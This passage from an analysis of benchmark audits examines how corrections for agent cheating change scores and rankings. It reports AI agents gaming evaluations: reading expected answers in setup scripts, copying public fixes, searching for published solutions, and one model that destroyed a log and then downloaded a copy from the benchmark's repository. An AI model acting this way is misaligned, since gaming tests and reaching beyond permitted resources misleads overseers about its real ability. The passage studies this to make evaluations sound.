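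This small correction mattered because Gemma passed so few tasks. Removing three passes from an agent in the 812-task example would lower its score by only 0.4 percentage points.

On WebArena, the auditors applied the same test to 50 runs, 37 of which had passed, and found no agent that had skipped the forum. The test misses an agent that visits a forum, sees that an earlier run has already subscribed, and stops. The auditors confirmed one such case by hand and counted the pass as earned. This is debatable, since the agent had correctly seen that there was nothing left to do. If the pass was unearned, the count of zero is too low.

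The team had already removed another task for every setup because an agent could pass it by doing nothing. The task's check only confirmed that three forums were missing from the subscription list.

### Corrections that changed no ranks

Auditing barely changed OWE-Bench's scores. Its auditors found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), but 30 of these had already scored zero. Setting the other eight to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points, which was too little to change the ranking because the closest two models were 0.4 points apart. The benchmark's design probably helped, because the verifier runs separately from the agent's workspace and no attempt to tamper with the verifier raised a score.

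A small correction for cheating doesn't rule out other problems with a score. OWE-Bench lets agents test their work on provided cases but grades them on hidden ones. Grading on the provided cases would have moved Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth. This difference has more to do with overfitting than with cheating, and a search for exploits could miss much of it.

The K2 Team's audit covered 712 runs, eight on each of 89 tasks, and 500 of the runs had passed. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge flagged 24 of these passes, spread over ten tasks. In eight of the flagged passes, the model had read the expected answer in a setup script, and in five it had copied a fix from the public version of the project. Counting all 24 as failures lowered the score by 3.3 points, while discarding them would have lowered it by one point, to 69.2%.

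In one flagged run, the model accidentally destroyed the database log it was supposed to recover. It then found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded a fresh copy of the log and carried out the recovery itself. It would have failed that attempt without the download, but it might have passed another in which it didn't destroy the log. Since the model tried every task eight times, its other attempts at the ten affected tasks could give a rough estimate of q without any new runs. *K2-Horizon* doesn't report the results of those attempts.

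With the corrected score, K2-Horizon still ranks second among the five open-weight models in its comparison, but its lead over third-placed MiniMax M3 falls from 5.0 points to 1.7. The smaller lead is unfair to K2-Horizon because the team did not audit MiniMax M3's score. A leaderboard that mixes audited and unaudited scores puts developers who check their own passes at a disadvantage.

### When subtraction and reruns disagree

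The audit by Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode shows how misleading the strict rate can be. They gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating. The "standard" set told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. The "severe" set listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

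Without any instruction about cheating, the models recorded 210 passes, 78 of which showed signs of cheating. Subtracting those 78 lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating, but the models may have been able to solve some of those challenges honestly. They averaged 36.0% clean passes under the standard instructions about cheating and 34.4% under the severe ones, so the 26.1% figure probably understates what they could do by eight to ten points.

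The difference was much larger for some models. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, no instruction | 82.6% | 82.6% | 43.5% |
| Strict, no instruction | 34.8% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| Cheated passes discarded, no instruction | 66.7% | 78.9% | 13.3% |
| Clean passes, standard instructions | 87.0% | 73.9% | 39.1% |
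| Clean passes, severe instructions | 60.9% | 69.6% | 30.4% |

Opus 4.8 tied with two other models for second place on the raw rate. It ranked eighth on the strict rate, behind the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it had more clean passes than any other model under the standard instructions. It probably cheated mostly on challenges it could solve anyway, so subtracting the cheated passes mainly measured how often it took shortcuts.

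Each model attempted each challenge once under each set of instructions, so chance could explain differences of two or three challenges, including the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 under the standard instructions. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20.

The labels may also make the strict rates too low. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the run contained any sign of cheating, whether or not the model needed it. If a model searched for a published solution, found nothing and solved the challenge itself, its pass would still count as cheated. This broad definition is one reason they found far more cheating on Cybench than NIST did.

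Telling a model not to cheat leaves the benchmark's shortcuts in place. The models still produced 30 cheated passes under the standard instructions and 11 under the severe ones. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on more challenges with the standard instruction (69.6%) than without it (30.4%). A proper repair would remove internet access and keep the answers out of the agent's environment.

### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same tasks

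Luo and colleagues found that the violation rate on SWE-bench Pro, which is based on passes, fell from 73.5% for Fable 5 to 11.1% for Fable 5.1. Part of this drop could come from a change in which tasks the models passed. If a newer model stops using a shortcut and can't solve the task without it, the task becomes a failure and no longer counts in the rate.

The comparison included 13 fewer tasks for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 committed violations on 24 (66.7%) and Fable 5.1 on 4 (11.1%). Limiting the comparison to these shared tasks reduces the gap in violation rates from 62 percentage points to 56, so the change in which tasks were passed explains only a small part of the gap.

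Matching leaves out the tasks on which Fable 5 cheated and Fable 5.1 failed. Across all 70 attempted tasks, which include these, Fable 5 had violations on 55.7% and Fable 5.1 on 5.7%.

These figures show how often the models cheated, but it is harder to compare how well they did the work. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36. If we count only passes without violations, Fable 5.1 leads by 32 to 13, but this assumes that Fable 5 would have failed all 39 tasks it passed with a violation. Some of those tasks might have been passed anyway. If that share is the same for both models, Fable 5 is ahead if it exceeds 54%.

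Fable 5.1's results suggest that the true value could be close to that. In the matched comparison, Fable 5 had violations on 36 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of these, at most four through violations of its own, so it passed 56% to 67% of the 36 tasks without a violation. If Fable 5 could have passed the same share without violations, the two models would have nearly equal scores. Fable 5.1 may also have had fewer opportunities to cheat, because the two models had different access. Finding out which model is better at the tasks would require running both on repaired versions with the same access.

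The definition of U can also change which of two agents ranks higher. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks in its part of the audit, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96. Removing only violations leaves Codex ahead, 98.1% to 92.3%. Removing every unearned pass puts Astra ahead, 88.5% to 70.2%, because another 29 of Codex's passes were unearned. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks the older models had already passed. If so, these percentages are a poor estimate of scores on the full benchmark, but the reversal still shows why auditors have to say which passes they removed.
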